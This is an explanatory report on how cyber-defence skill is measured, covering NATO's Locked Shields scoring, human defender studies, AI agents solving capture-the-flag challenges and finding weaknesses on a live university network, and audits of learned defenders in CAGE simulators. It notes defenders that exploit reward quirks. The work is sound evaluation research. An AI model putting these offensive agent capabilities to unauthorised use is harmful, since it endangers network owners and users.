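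The AISI trial also shows how much a measurement can depend on how it is taken. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to obtain credentials and other activity. In a range that deducts points for alerts, the same agent could look stealthy or careless depending on which system the designers installed.

The source-code review produced the most reports of serious weaknesses, but when an experienced engineer checked them, many of the model's findings turned out to be less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Sorting through the reports made this the most time-consuming of the three methods for AISI's staff, although it had been the easiest to start.

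## How have human experts been assessed in ranges?

Most public results for skilled people come from large team exercises. Organisers run these mainly for training and keep score partly to motivate the teams. Controlled studies reveal more about individual defenders, but they use much simpler networks, and few of their participants are experts.

### How Locked Shields measures a team

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs Locked Shields from Tallinn every year. Ottis (2024), in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*, traces it to a 2008 exercise between Estonia and Sweden. According to NATO CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), the 2026 exercise had 16 teams, more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, and about 8,000 attacks over two days. Each team plays a force sent to help a fictional ally, Berylia,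 and defends power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, for the first time, an election system.

All teams start in identical conditions and have a day to study their network before the attacks begin. The red team can use any type of attack but follows a campaign plan with timed objectives. Blue teams may not attack anyone or disconnect their systems, so they can't protect a network by isolating everything on it.

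Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022) helped to design the scoring and explain it in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*. Uptime and resistance to attacks carry equal weight, to discourage teams from taking systems offline. The red team usually leaves attacks on availability until the end, so most downtime comes from the defenders' own precautions.

The organisers check uptime in two ways. First, a program tests the services at short intervals. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the system it uses. Second, people playing ordinary users open a support ticket whenever something doesn't work, and the team loses more points the longer the ticket stays open. These people can catch a team that runs a dummy service, which passes the automated tests but is useless to users.

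The simulated users also help the red team by opening malicious files on request. The exercise therefore tests what defenders do after someone has been tricked, but not whether they could have prevented the trick.

Technical tasks, including a forensics contest similar to capture the flag, make up 65–75% of the score. The rest comes from reporting, legal work and dealing with the media. In each of the four attack phases, a team submits a situation report for its commanders and a report on the threats it has found. Evaluators grade these reports from 0 to 12, and software converts the grades into points.

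### How four teams scored in 2024

The organisers of Locked Shields usually announce only the best teams. SecurityWeek lists the top three of 2026 in no particular order, and the Spanish Defence Staff's *Spain achieves its strategic objectives in the 'Locked Shields 2026' exercise* (2026) reports that Spain's team came 12th. When the organisers withheld the rankings in 2021, most teams posted their totals in the general chat, so anyone could work out the order.

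Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, gives a much fuller account of four of the 18 teams from 2024. The table adds up their losses from the three kinds of attack and leaves out some smaller categories:

| Team | People | Attacks | Availability | Usability | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 118 | −6,361 | 16,368 | 9,120 | 9,511 | 54,003 |
| H | 240 | −9,610 | 14,908 | 8,411 | 14,505 | 55,069 |
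| J | 285 | −4,291 | 15,634 | 9,752 | 12,158 | 62,527 |
| P | 205 | −4,658 | 16,463 | 10,371 | 14,478 | 63,053 |
| Average of all 18 | – | −8,938 | 15,420 | 8,667 | 12,226 | 54,246 |

Team H lost more points to attacks than team F and also did worse on availability and usability. It was 5,418 points behind across these categories but finished 1,066 points ahead overall, mainly because its legal work earned 4,994 points more than team F's. The total score is therefore a poor measure of how well a team defends a network. Researchers comparing these teams with an automated defender would do better to use only the attack and availability scores.

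The people playing the users also rated each team on how well it solved problems and how pleasant it was to deal with. Keeping services usable is evidently a different skill from running a good help desk, since team P had the highest usability score of the four but a rating of only 13.9, compared with 17.1 for team F.

The teams also had different aims. J and P wanted to win, whereas H wanted to give as many people as possible some experience, and 60–70% of its members were new. Not every team faced quite the same attackers, and some red-team members are more skilled than others. Mäses and colleagues concede that treating all teams equally is impossible, although workshops before the exercise reduce the differences.

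Comparing scores across years is even harder. The organisers reset the scoring weights each year, and NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) mentions a redesigned system that rewards collaboration and resilience. Early versions of the exercise also gave extra points for helping other teams. Smeets, a researcher who has written about military cyber exercises, reports that cooperation proved hard to measure and to reconcile with a competition.

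### Other exercises and student competitions

Granåsen and Andersson studied Baltic Cyber Shield, a 2010 predecessor of Locked Shields. As Tammsoo recounts, they used six methods, including automatic checks of services, analysis of intrusion logs, observers' reports and surveys of the teams. They concluded that no single measure was enough. The observers' reports and surveys helped explain the technical results. For example, teams whose communication broke down failed to report incidents in time and so lost points.

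In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, US student teams keep services running during an attack while completing tasks from the organisers. An analysis of the 2020 regional contests, which Tammsoo also summarises, found that more experienced teams scored significantly higher on uptime, these tasks and limiting attacks. A 2018 study of cyber defence competitions, in which trained observers watched teams work together, found that collaboration, experience and specialised roles predicted whether teams detected and stopped attacks in time.

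Technical faults in the range can also affect these scores. The *Regionals Debrief* (2026) from the organisers of NECCDC, the north-eastern contest, reports 88 support tickets, 50 of them about infrastructure. A team may lose points for downtime it did not cause unless the organisers correct for it, as Locked Shields can by awarding bonus points.

### What a team score hides about its members

Team J prepared a script to strengthen its computers against attack, but because of a misunderstanding nobody ran it in the first phase. The red team's attacks on the simulated users succeeded, and Team J lost points. The score doesn't show whether the script's author was good at the job, or who should have run it.

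Responsibilities also shift during an exercise. Team F's leader moved people into forensics on the second day, but too late to recover the team's score. In team P, some members had to rotate between machines because the team had too few defenders to cover each one. Two equally skilled people could therefore have had very different chances of success.

One person's success can deprive a colleague of the chance to show a skill. Mäses and colleagues point out that in a closely connected exercise, a team that keeps attackers out has fewer crises to explain to the public, so its media staff might look weaker than those of a team with many crises.

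Separate contests solve part of this problem. The President's Cup, a competition for US federal employees, names separate champions for defence, offence and teams, according to Nextgov's *CISA unveils President’s Cup Cybersecurity Competition winners* (2026). But organisers would still need records of each team member's actions to find out what one person contributed.

### Individual defenders against scripted attackers

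In *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023), 120 people each defended a simulated network of seven machines. The players saw a list of the machines, with any detected activity and signs of compromise. At each step, they could monitor the whole network, or analyse, restore or remove an intruder from one machine. They lost points for every machine on which the attacker had administrator rights, and their pay depended partly on their score.

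In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, the researchers randomly assigned each player to defend against one of two scripted attackers. Beeline uses prior knowledge of the network to go straight for the most important server. Meander explores the network and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. The game was adapted from a CAGE scenario, so people and programs can attempt the same defence.

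After two short practice games, each person played seven games of 25 steps, with no time limit:

| Average per game | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points a passive defender would lose | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the main server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps needed to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

People lost more points to Beeline, but Beeline is also the more destructive attacker. Against either attacker, they lost about 35% of the points they would have lost by doing nothing, so by that measure they defended about equally well against both.

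Practice had the clearer effect. Losses to Beeline started high and fell over the seven games as players learned to anticipate its route and act before it arrived, while losses to Meander hardly changed. Since nobody played against both attackers, the results don't show whether the players had become better defenders in general or had only learned how Beeline behaves.

The study also mainly tested non-experts. Only 12 of the 120 players had both more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field. If these 12 were split evenly, six would have faced each attacker, too few to compare reliably with the other players.

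### Individual defenders against a learning attacker

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) tested 80 software and IT workers against an attacker that learned during the session. In each of 40 rounds, the defender chose one of six points in a simulated cloud network to protect, and the attacker chose one to attack. The attack succeeded if they chose differently. Half the participants also saw forecasts of how the attack was likely to spread.

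The score was the share of the data that stayed protected, so even a poor defender could score highly. If all six points held equal amounts of data, a defender who guessed wrong in every round would still score 83%.

The average over all 40 rounds also combines results against very different opponents, since the attacker chose at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds but only 8% in the last ten. People did better than two automated defenders in rounds 1–10, worse in rounds 11–20, and better again after that. These differences were small, and Aref and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance, because 40 people and 40 runs of a program are different kinds of sample.

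The forecasts made no reliable difference. In the last ten rounds, people who saw them protected 1.5 percentage points more of the data, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Participants had also chosen which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

People were more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure, but the automated defenders showed no such pattern. Two defenders with the same average score can therefore make decisions differently.

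### What separates experts from novices?

The evidence is limited. The path-based scores described earlier were higher for a senior tester than for a junior tester or a student, but the comparison included only one person at each level. Results from student competitions cover many more people, but they are for teams and compare students only with other students.

Of four Locked Shields teams, team H had the largest share of newcomers and lost the most points to attacks. Team J, with 30–40% newcomers, lost the fewest. But a newcomer to Locked Shields may have worked in security for years, and team H's representative rated the team's expertise as high. Team H also had trouble with slow connections to the range. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of experience with the exercise, security expertise and connection speed.

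An interviewee from team F said that some less experienced members hesitated to act and passed decisions to senior colleagues, which slowed the team's response. This was one person's recollection nine months later, but it suggests that expertise in a control task includes confidence about when to act, which a quiz or a capture-the-flag challenge would hardly measure.

### What a fair human baseline needs

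Researchers who compare an agent with humans need to specify which humans. Online workers, students and professional testers are all reasonable choices, but they support different claims. Participants also need a reason to try, such as the performance bonus that Prebot and colleagues paid.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that compared human attackers only with each other and are a good model for equal conditions. Each experiment had 19 or 20 skilled participants, who each worked for two eight-hour days on a separate copy of the same company network, with about 40 machines and simulated staff. They all started with the same access and tools, and were told which areas to leave alone. The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and the attackers' own notes to follow each person's work.

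The experiments were designed to study biased thinking, so two of the three contained bait. One file, for instance, hinted at login details that offered a faster but riskier way in. Only the second experiment, which had no bait, would be suitable as an ordinary baseline. Giving participants identical tools can also handicap professionals, who may work more slowly without the software they normally use. Researchers comparing professionals with an agent could let them install their own software and record what they chose.

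The agent and the people need the same information about the network, the goal and the scoring. If the agent is told that the network contains a planted weakness, the people should be told too.

Practice is harder to equalise. Players improved against Beeline within seven short games, so a score from the first game would have underestimated what they could do. A learning agent may have trained on the same network for millions of steps. Researchers could compare people's first attempts with agents' results on unfamiliar networks, and people's results after practice with agents' results on familiar ones.

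The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference that matters. Researchers often express this as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16/*d*²

people. With 40 people per group, Aref and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.63 or more. In the game against Beeline, the standard deviation was 50.7 points, nearly as large as the average loss. If a new study had the same spread, a *d* of 0.63 would be 32 points, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 400 people per group. Few studies could recruit that many experts. In a test on a network called ADS-24, discussed below, there were only five human defenders.

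### Measured times and estimated times

Researchers often describe a task by how long it takes a person. That time may be an estimate, as is AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones. Estimates take little effort and may be the only option for very long tasks, but an expert who already knows the solution can easily forget how long it takes to find. Any error in the estimate carries over into a comparison with an agent's recorded time.

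Measured completion times can also mislead, because some people don't finish. Suppose ten people attempt a challenge with an eight-hour limit. Two solve it in six hours each, and the others run out of time. The average for those who finished is six hours, but the median person needs more than eight, and nobody knows how much more. A fair report would give the time limit and the number who failed along with the times of those who succeeded.

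### People and agents in attack tasks

Two studies from the research organisation RAND show how quickly a human result can become outdated. In the first, novices and more technical participants, some with a background in security, had eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag challenges and could consult the leading chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots brought no statistically significant improvement.

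In 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 as its models. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process got stuck.

This is strong evidence that novices can now get results they couldn't get a year earlier. It is much weaker evidence about agents and human experts, because most participants were not specialists. The models were newer than the chatbots and did the work themselves instead of giving advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

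One agent reused another model's progress, so its time and cost understate what solving the challenge from a fresh start would take. Sperisen and colleagues treat the reuse as a finding in its own right, since a real attacker could save time the same way on a system that its owners had not fully cleaned up. They also recommend adding active defenders to future tests.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating agents, competed directly with professionals to find weaknesses on a university network of 8,000 hosts. It outperformed nine of the ten human participants. The network was live, not a range, so nobody had designed it to suit an agent.

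ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten people, but ten is a small sample of the profession. If its score is treated as fixed, the Wilson interval for the share of comparable professionals it would outscore runs from about 60% to 98%, which could mean a modest majority or nearly all of them. Its own score might also change if it repeated the test.

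## What do the scores of learning defenders in simulated networks show?

Researchers most often compare learning defenders on the CAGE challenges, contests built on the CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) simulator. A working group of the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, runs the contests. The organisers explain in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) that they supply a network and scripted attackers, and each team submits a defender. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), the first three contests lasted three months each. CAGE 1 and 2 used a small company network, CAGE 3 a shifting network of drones, and CAGE 4 a larger organisation with several defenders.

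In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning in use on a real organisation's network. Researchers have tested these defenders almost exclusively in simulation or on emulated networks of modest size.

### One step of defence in CAGE 2

The CAGE 2 network has 13 hosts: five in the user subnet, four in the enterprise subnet (including the defender's own machine) and four in the operational subnet. At each step the defender receives 52 bits, four for each host, and chooses one of 145 actions. Two of these, "sleep" and "monitor", apply to no particular host. The defender can use "analyse", "remove" and "restore" on any of the 13 hosts, which makes 39 more. The other 104 place decoys, fake services that waste an attacker's attempts.

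Suppose the attacker has just broken into an enterprise server and has an ordinary user's rights there. The next step might go like this:

1. **Alert.** The server's four bits change to show suspicious activity. They don't always, because the simulated monitoring misses about 5 infections in 100, as *Automated Cyber Defence* notes.
2. **Choice.** Analysing the server would settle whether it is infected but would use up the step. Removing the attacker costs no points but works only while the attacker has user rights. Restoring the server works in either case and carries a penalty, since it interrupts the server's work. The defender chooses to remove.
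3. **Attacker's move.** The attacker tries to gain an administrator's rights on the server. It no longer has access, so the attempt fails.
4. **Reward.** The simulator deducts points for every host on which the attacker has administrator's rights, and more for valuable hosts. This server adds nothing to the penalty. If the defender had waited, the server could have cost points at every step until someone restored it.

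In this example the defender moves first, as Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*. Bates and colleagues say that the attacker moves first as standard. This disagreement is a problem because some defenders did very badly when McFadden and colleagues changed the order.

The organisers tested each entry against the direct attacker B-Line and the more exploratory Meander. They also included an attacker that does nothing, to catch defenders that disrupt a healthy network. Each entry faced each attacker 1,000 times at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), and its final score was the sum of the nine average scores.

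With so few attackers, part of the task is to recognise which script is running. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the team that won CAGE 1 made use of this by training one specialist against B-Line, another against Meander, and a third policy that only selected which specialist to use. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that this defender lost an average of 8.09 points to B-Line over 100 steps, in a game where the defender loses 10 points per step for a compromised operational server. That score is excellent, but it is weak evidence of how the defender would perform against an attacker it had not trained against.

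Claypoole and colleagues examined the actions of two of the best CAGE 2 defenders. About 56% of the actions taken by the winner, from Cardiff University, were attempts to remove attackers. Only 0.26% of its actions were removals from a host where the attacker had user rights, so roughly one removal in 200 could have achieved anything. It still did well because CAGE 2 doesn't penalize useless removals, though on a real server, stopping programs at random would annoy people. In 65–70% of the cases where the two defenders restored a host, the attacker had only user rights, and a removal would have been enough, without any penalty.

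The other defender, Mindrake, relied mostly on decoys. It came third, slightly behind Cardiff against both active attackers, and the pattern of break-ins was much the same for the two defenders. One can therefore tell little about how a defender works from its CAGE 2 score.

The simulator also had bugs. *CybORG++* (2024) found that several of the defender's actions didn't work as intended. For example, one type of decoy was identified as another. The bugs probably influenced the strategies defenders learned. Many later studies, including those of Bates and of McFadden, use a corrected and faster copy called MiniCAGE.

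### What CAGE 4 adds

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the CAGE 4 network, which has eight zones. Two deployed networks have two zones each, a headquarters has three, and a contractor's network, where the attacker starts, has one. Four defenders protect one deployed zone each, a fifth protects the headquarters, and the contractor's network has no defender. The simulator generates new zones for every run, with 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines in each, so the five defenders protect between 28 and 112 machines in total.

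A run lasts 500 steps and has three phases, each with different limits on which zones can communicate. Simulated users work throughout. They set off false alarms, and occasionally one falls for a phishing message and lets the attacker in. The team loses points when users can't do their work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts operations. Actions take time, unlike in CAGE 2. A restore takes five steps, a removal three, and an analysis or a decoy two.

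Researchers usually compare new CAGE 4 defenders with KEEP or H-MARL Expert. KEEP treats the network as a graph and its actions as operations on the graph's machines and connections, so it can handle a network of any size. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that KEEP came fifth in the contest, behind four entries that relied on heuristics, meaning hand-written rules. Heuristics had also done best in CAGE 3. H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender with several sub-policies, appeared after the contest, and its published score would have put it third.

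So learning defenders had not beaten rule-based ones by the end of the contest. KEEP and H-MARL became the reference defenders because their creators released the code and the trained policies, which none of the top four teams did.

### How precise is a CAGE 4 score?

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of CAGE 4. They began by reproducing the scores of both reference defenders, using four sets of 100 runs for each:

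| Defender | Published score | Reproduced score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −140.61 to −122.08 |

A team that does nothing scores −6,592.68, so by their published scores both defenders prevent at least about 97% of the possible loss. The 60-point gap between their scores is much too large to be due to chance.

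Smaller gaps are less conclusive. The top two entries in the contest scored −113.81 and −118.46, a difference of 4.65 points, while the intervals in the table are about 20 points wide.

Most of the noise in the scores comes from the defender. KEEP assigns each action a probability and draws one at random. The official evaluation fixes the random numbers that generate the networks but not the ones used to draw KEEP's actions, and on the same 100 networks KEEP scored −183.51, −187.32, −196.09 and −198.44.

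Rice and colleagues separated the two sources of variation. When KEEP repeated a run on the same network, its scores had a standard deviation of 59.39 points. The standard deviation between networks was only 21.03. The share of the variance due to KEEP's own choices is therefore

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 88.9%

The share of the variance ranges from 72% to almost 100%, and a few very bad runs account for much of this uncertainty. Without the five most variable runs, the share is still 72%.

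An average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the top two entries were as noisy as KEEP, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 8.9, nearly twice the gap that decided first place. Separating them reliably would take at least 1,400 runs each. Nobody can check how noisy they were, because the code isn't public. By contrast, the earlier CAGE 2 had 1,000 runs per condition and published confidence intervals.

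The way a defender chooses its actions can affect its score more than all the factors above, but this information is often missing from published tables. When the researchers made KEEP always take its highest-rated action, its score fell from −187.32 to −552.22.

### Dropped actions and the charge for restoring

Actions take several steps in CAGE 4, so a defender can receive a new order while it is still busy. The simulator then discards the order without an error message. The manual includes an instruction to wait, and the simulator's maintainers say the behaviour is intentional. But the observation described in the manual doesn't include whether a defender is busy.

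The simulator also deducts one point for every restore that a team orders, even one that the simulator has just discarded. The manual's reward tables leave out this deduction.

KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because each has its own code to check whether a defender is busy. To measure the check's effect on scores, Rice and colleagues switched it off. KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −286.90, almost entirely because of penalties for discarded restores. H-MARL's score fell by 146 points, from −136.43 to −282.41, although its defenders carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 runs and so defended the network equally well.

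Even with the check on, the charge makes up a large part of the score. KEEP orders an average of 77.46 restores per run, so the charge accounts for 77.46 (41.4%) of the 187.32 points KEEP loses. For H-MARL the share is 27.3%. H-MARL was 50.89 points ahead in these runs, and 40.3 of those points came from ordering fewer restores.

A penalty for restoring is reasonable, since a machine is out of use while someone reinstalls it. But a reader who doesn't know about the penalty would probably conclude that H-MARL is much better at keeping users working and attackers away from services, when those account for only about 10 points of the gap. The split doesn't explain why KEEP restores machines more often, though it may be because KEEP has more intruders to deal with.

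Rice and colleagues discovered the discarded orders through their own mistake of sending orders to busy defenders. They wanted to measure what a human supervisor could add to a learned defender, and started with a scripted supervisor that could see which machines the attacker held and ordered restores. It recovered 48.7% of the extra loss caused by a harsher attacker for KEEP, but only 14.0% for H-MARL. H-MARL's defenders were busy more of the time, and the simulator had carried out only 35.8% of the supervisor's orders to them, compared with 60.5% for KEEP. This made H-MARL's design seem harder to direct. When the supervisor waited until a defender was free, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL.

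Other researchers may have had the same trouble. Rice and colleagues point to the language-model defender in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. In one run, the defender gave 499 reasons for its actions. In one group of 101 reasons, it noted that a decoy was still in progress but ordered an analysis anyway. The simulator would have discarded any such order.

Measures that look more objective than the reward can be just as hard to interpret. Some papers report precision, the share of a defender's recovery actions that hit a compromised machine. Judged by the simulator's true state, 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct. The figure is 71.6% if a restore counts as correct whenever the defender had seen some alert about the machine since last cleaning it. ACDZero, a newer defender, has a published precision of 71%, compared with 61% for KEEP, but the paper doesn't define a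 correct recovery, so those two figures are of little use for judging which defender recovers machines better.

### What happened when the attacker changed

The standard CAGE 4 attacker picks each action from a table of probabilities. Rice and colleagues wrote a variant called Wrecker that has the same actions but different probabilities. It gains control of machines faster, spends more of its time disrupting them, and tends to return to machines it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1,115.65 and H-MARL's from −136.43 to −842.76, making both losses about six times as large.

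The researchers also tested KEEP against versions in between, which show where the damage came from. The percentages are the weight the attacker gives to machines it already controls when it picks a target:

| Attacker | KEEP's score |
|---|---|
| Standard | −187 |
| Faster and more disruptive, with random targets | −317 |
| The same, with 16% weight | −539 |
| The same, with 32% weight | −773 |
| The same, with 64% weight (Wrecker) | −1,116 |

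Most of the fall came from the attacker's persistence with machines it had already taken, and only a small part came from speed and aggression. A real intruder with a useful foothold might well persist in the same way.

Wrecker was designed to be harmful, so KEEP's score of −1,116 against it isn't an estimate of how KEEP would do against a typical attacker. Against several other scripted attackers, KEEP did better than its published score, with a best average of −98.52. H-MARL still scored higher than KEEP against Wrecker, so the change of attacker altered their scores but not their ranking. Other rankings might not hold under such a change.

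### Training the same defender again

Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's released training program, which had used only one network layout, and then retrained KEEP from scratch three times. They used the training budget at which, according to a comment in the code, improvement stops. The new defenders scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only the last score matches that of the released version.

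The spread of 127 points is larger than the gap between KEEP and H-MARL. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so part of the spread may come from differences in how fast they learned. Either way, a single training run in which a new defender beats KEEP by 50 points does not show that the new method is better.

The researchers also trained four pairs of defenders, one in each pair with the check for busy defenders and one without. After 100 updates, the defender without the check was ahead in all four pairs, by 454 to 1,654 points. From 200 updates until the comparison ended at 400, it was behind in all four. Stopping at 100 would have led to the opposite conclusion. With only four pairs, there is a one-in-eight chance that the same version would be ahead in all of them even if the check made no difference.

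### What a published score should disclose

Rice and colleagues read the CAGE 4 leaderboard and four papers from 2026 that compare defenders or attackers. None gave enough information to show that its numbers were comparable. One paper put its own design, with seven defenders, next to scores from the standard game with five. They recommend that anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 score state five things:

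- which trained policy and which version of the code produced the score, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained copy
- how the defender chose its actions, the random seeds, the number of runs, and what any "±" measures
- what was scored, by what rule and on which scenario
- which attacker the defender faced
- whether action counts are of orders given or actions carried out, with the number of restores for each

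Most of this would take a paragraph. The audit covers one simulator and two learned defenders, and the supervisor was a script, so the audit's numbers shouldn't be applied to other simulators. CAGE 2, for example, can't have the problem of discarded orders because its actions finish within a step. But the first four items would be useful for any range.

### How the reward changes the defender

The audit takes the CAGE reward as given. Bates and colleagues asked what happens when the defender trains on a different one. Most simulators use dense rewards, which add up many penalties at every step. Sparse rewards give points only in a few situations. The researchers trained 25 defenders for each combination of reward, network size and turn order in Yawning Titan, on networks of 2 to 50 machines, and counted how many machines the attacker held:

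| Reward during training | Average machines compromised |
|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 |
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 |
| −1 per compromised machine, with penalties for actions | 6.21 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 |
| −1 only if every machine is compromised | 10.29 |

The last reward fails because it gives the defender almost nothing to learn from. Once a defender can prevent total defeat, its reward stays at zero however much it improves. The first two rewards work partly because each run starts with a clean network, so even a beginner earns some points.

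On the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, the best possible average score is 0.90, because the attacker acts in 90% of steps and a perfect defender cleans up each time. All 25 defenders trained on each of the top two rewards reached this score, but none trained on either dense reward did.

The "perfect" defenders managed it by restoring a machine at every step, whether or not there had been an attack. Neither their reward nor the count of compromised machines penalized this. In CAGE 4, where each restore loses a point, the same habit would lower their score considerably. When the defender moved first instead, the defenders trained on the simple +1 reward placed decoys in more than 99% of steps. They had learned the turn order as much as the network, and when the order was random, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.90 to 6.91.

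In MiniCAGE, defenders trained with the simple +1 reward protected the most important server less well than those trained with the standard rewards, but they limited the attacker's access elsewhere more effectively. The attacker mostly stayed in the user subnet and had high-level access to enterprise hosts 1.31 times per run, compared with 21.80 under the standard rewards. The defenders trained with the +1 reward also restored machines less often, although they were not penalised for restoring them.

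### How common are these problems?

The 66 security papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed date from 2018 to 2025, and the researchers checked each one for 11 methodological pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper, and when the evidence was unclear they gave it the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least two of the pitfalls in full or in part, and the average was 5.8. These were among the most common:

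| Pitfall | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had run long enough | 71% |
| Training settings missing or incomplete | 68% |
| Too little analysis of how repeated training varies | 67% |
| Hidden information treated as if the agent could see it | 61% |
| Task not fully specified | 59% |
| Changing conditions, such as new attacker behaviour, not fully dealt with | 55% |

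Only seven of the papers are about automated network defence. The review also left out systems with several cooperating agents, so it doesn't cover CAGE 4 defenders like KEEP. But the audit found several of the same problems in work on those defenders, including unstated settings, unexamined variation between trained copies and a single fixed attacker.

McFadden and colleagues show in MiniCAGE how the first three pitfalls interact. They trained 20 defenders with standard settings and 20 more with each of three slight variations. After 2.5 million steps, two of the four groups had levelled off and the other two were still improving. A comparison at that point would partly measure how fast each group learned, and readers would need the full training curves to see this.

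### What simulated scores can support

Very large differences in score are still informative. They show that KEEP and H-MARL are clearly better than no defence, at least against the standard attacker. Failures in simulation matter too. If a defender's losses multiply by six when a scripted attacker behaves differently, there is little reason to trust it against a person who can change plans at will.

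Simulators are most useful for controlled comparisons of training methods. If researchers train several defenders with each method, using the same simulator, attackers and amount of training, a consistent difference in scores is probably due to the method. Many quirks of the simulator affect both methods equally, although one method can still score higher because its defenders exploit a quirk.

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, give a good example. During training, their method occasionally shows a language model a situation in which an attack is spreading and asks which action to take on each host. The defender then gets a small bonus, at most 0.01 points, when it chooses a recommended action. The language model plays no part once training is over. The researchers compared this with the same learning algorithm without advice, and with a more traditional way of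 adding bonuses, on CAGE 1 and 2. These are the CAGE 2 averages for the first two:

| Attacker | Training steps | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Line | 100,000 | −89.7 | −61.3 |
| B-Line | 300,000 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Meander | 100,000 | −139.9 | −98.8 |
| Meander | 300,000 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice clearly helped the defenders learn faster. The evidence that it improved their final performance is weaker, because the final scores differed by only 3.6 and 1.8 points and each test had 20 runs. Faster learning is useful even without better final scores, particularly for anyone who hopes to train on virtual machines.

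## Do trained defenders hold up on real machines, and how do they compare with people?

Defenders meant for real machines usually train in a simulator, where a run takes milliseconds instead of minutes, according to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025). Nyberg and colleagues ran the most informative test so far of whether this training carries over to real machines. Their experiment, published in September 2026, used a fairly large network in the Crate range, and five people attempted the same task as the trained defenders.

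### From the simulator to the machines

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the real network, users and attackers and their simulated versions. The modelling gap comes from turning a network's activity into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that a defender learns from, so it would remain even if the network were copied perfectly.

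Sim-to-real transfer takes four steps, and the Crate experiment ran into trouble at each of them.

1. **Model the network.** A program called Osquery collected the user accounts, operating system and network addresses of each machine. The researchers' software turned these into a model in the Meta Attack Language (MAL), which describes a network as a set of assets and the attack steps possible on each. One attack step can open the way to others. For example, an attacker who can eavesdrop on a network can try to read the data that passes through it. The model can be wrong about what is possible. The researchers had no practical way to detect each machine's weaknesses, so they assumed that every machine had one.
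2. **Train in simulation.** The simulator plays out attacks on the model, and the defender learns from them. KTH's *The Meta Attack Language (MAL) Simulator* (2026) explains that it can also draw the time each attack step takes from a probability distribution. Here the attacker may behave unrealistically. In the simulator, a good defender could shut the attacker out completely, but in Crate this turned out to be impossible.
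3. **Translate the alerts.** The simulator reports attack steps directly, whereas real monitoring software reports events in its own categories. The researchers ran the attacker and the simulated users for a week and assigned the resulting alerts to 11 attack steps by hand. They included most alerts, whatever had caused them, so as to miss few attacks, and accepted more false alarms in return. Because of a mistake, one attack step never matched any alert, so the defenders could not see it at all.
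4. **Translate the defender's choices.** Software turns a choice such as "isolate the file server" into a command. The defenders assumed that their commands always worked, but some failed because the monitoring system's queue was full. In early runs, simulated users also switched machines back on after a defender had switched them off.

The third step can fail even if the defender is good at recognising attacks. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared two defenders that detected equally many attacks. Their results diverged when the format of the alerts changed, and the researchers traced the loss to how the defenders interpreted the data. Hicks and colleagues warn of a related mistake, which they call "magic" observations. A simulator can easily give the defender a list of the machines the attacker controls, but no monitoring tool can reliably identify them.

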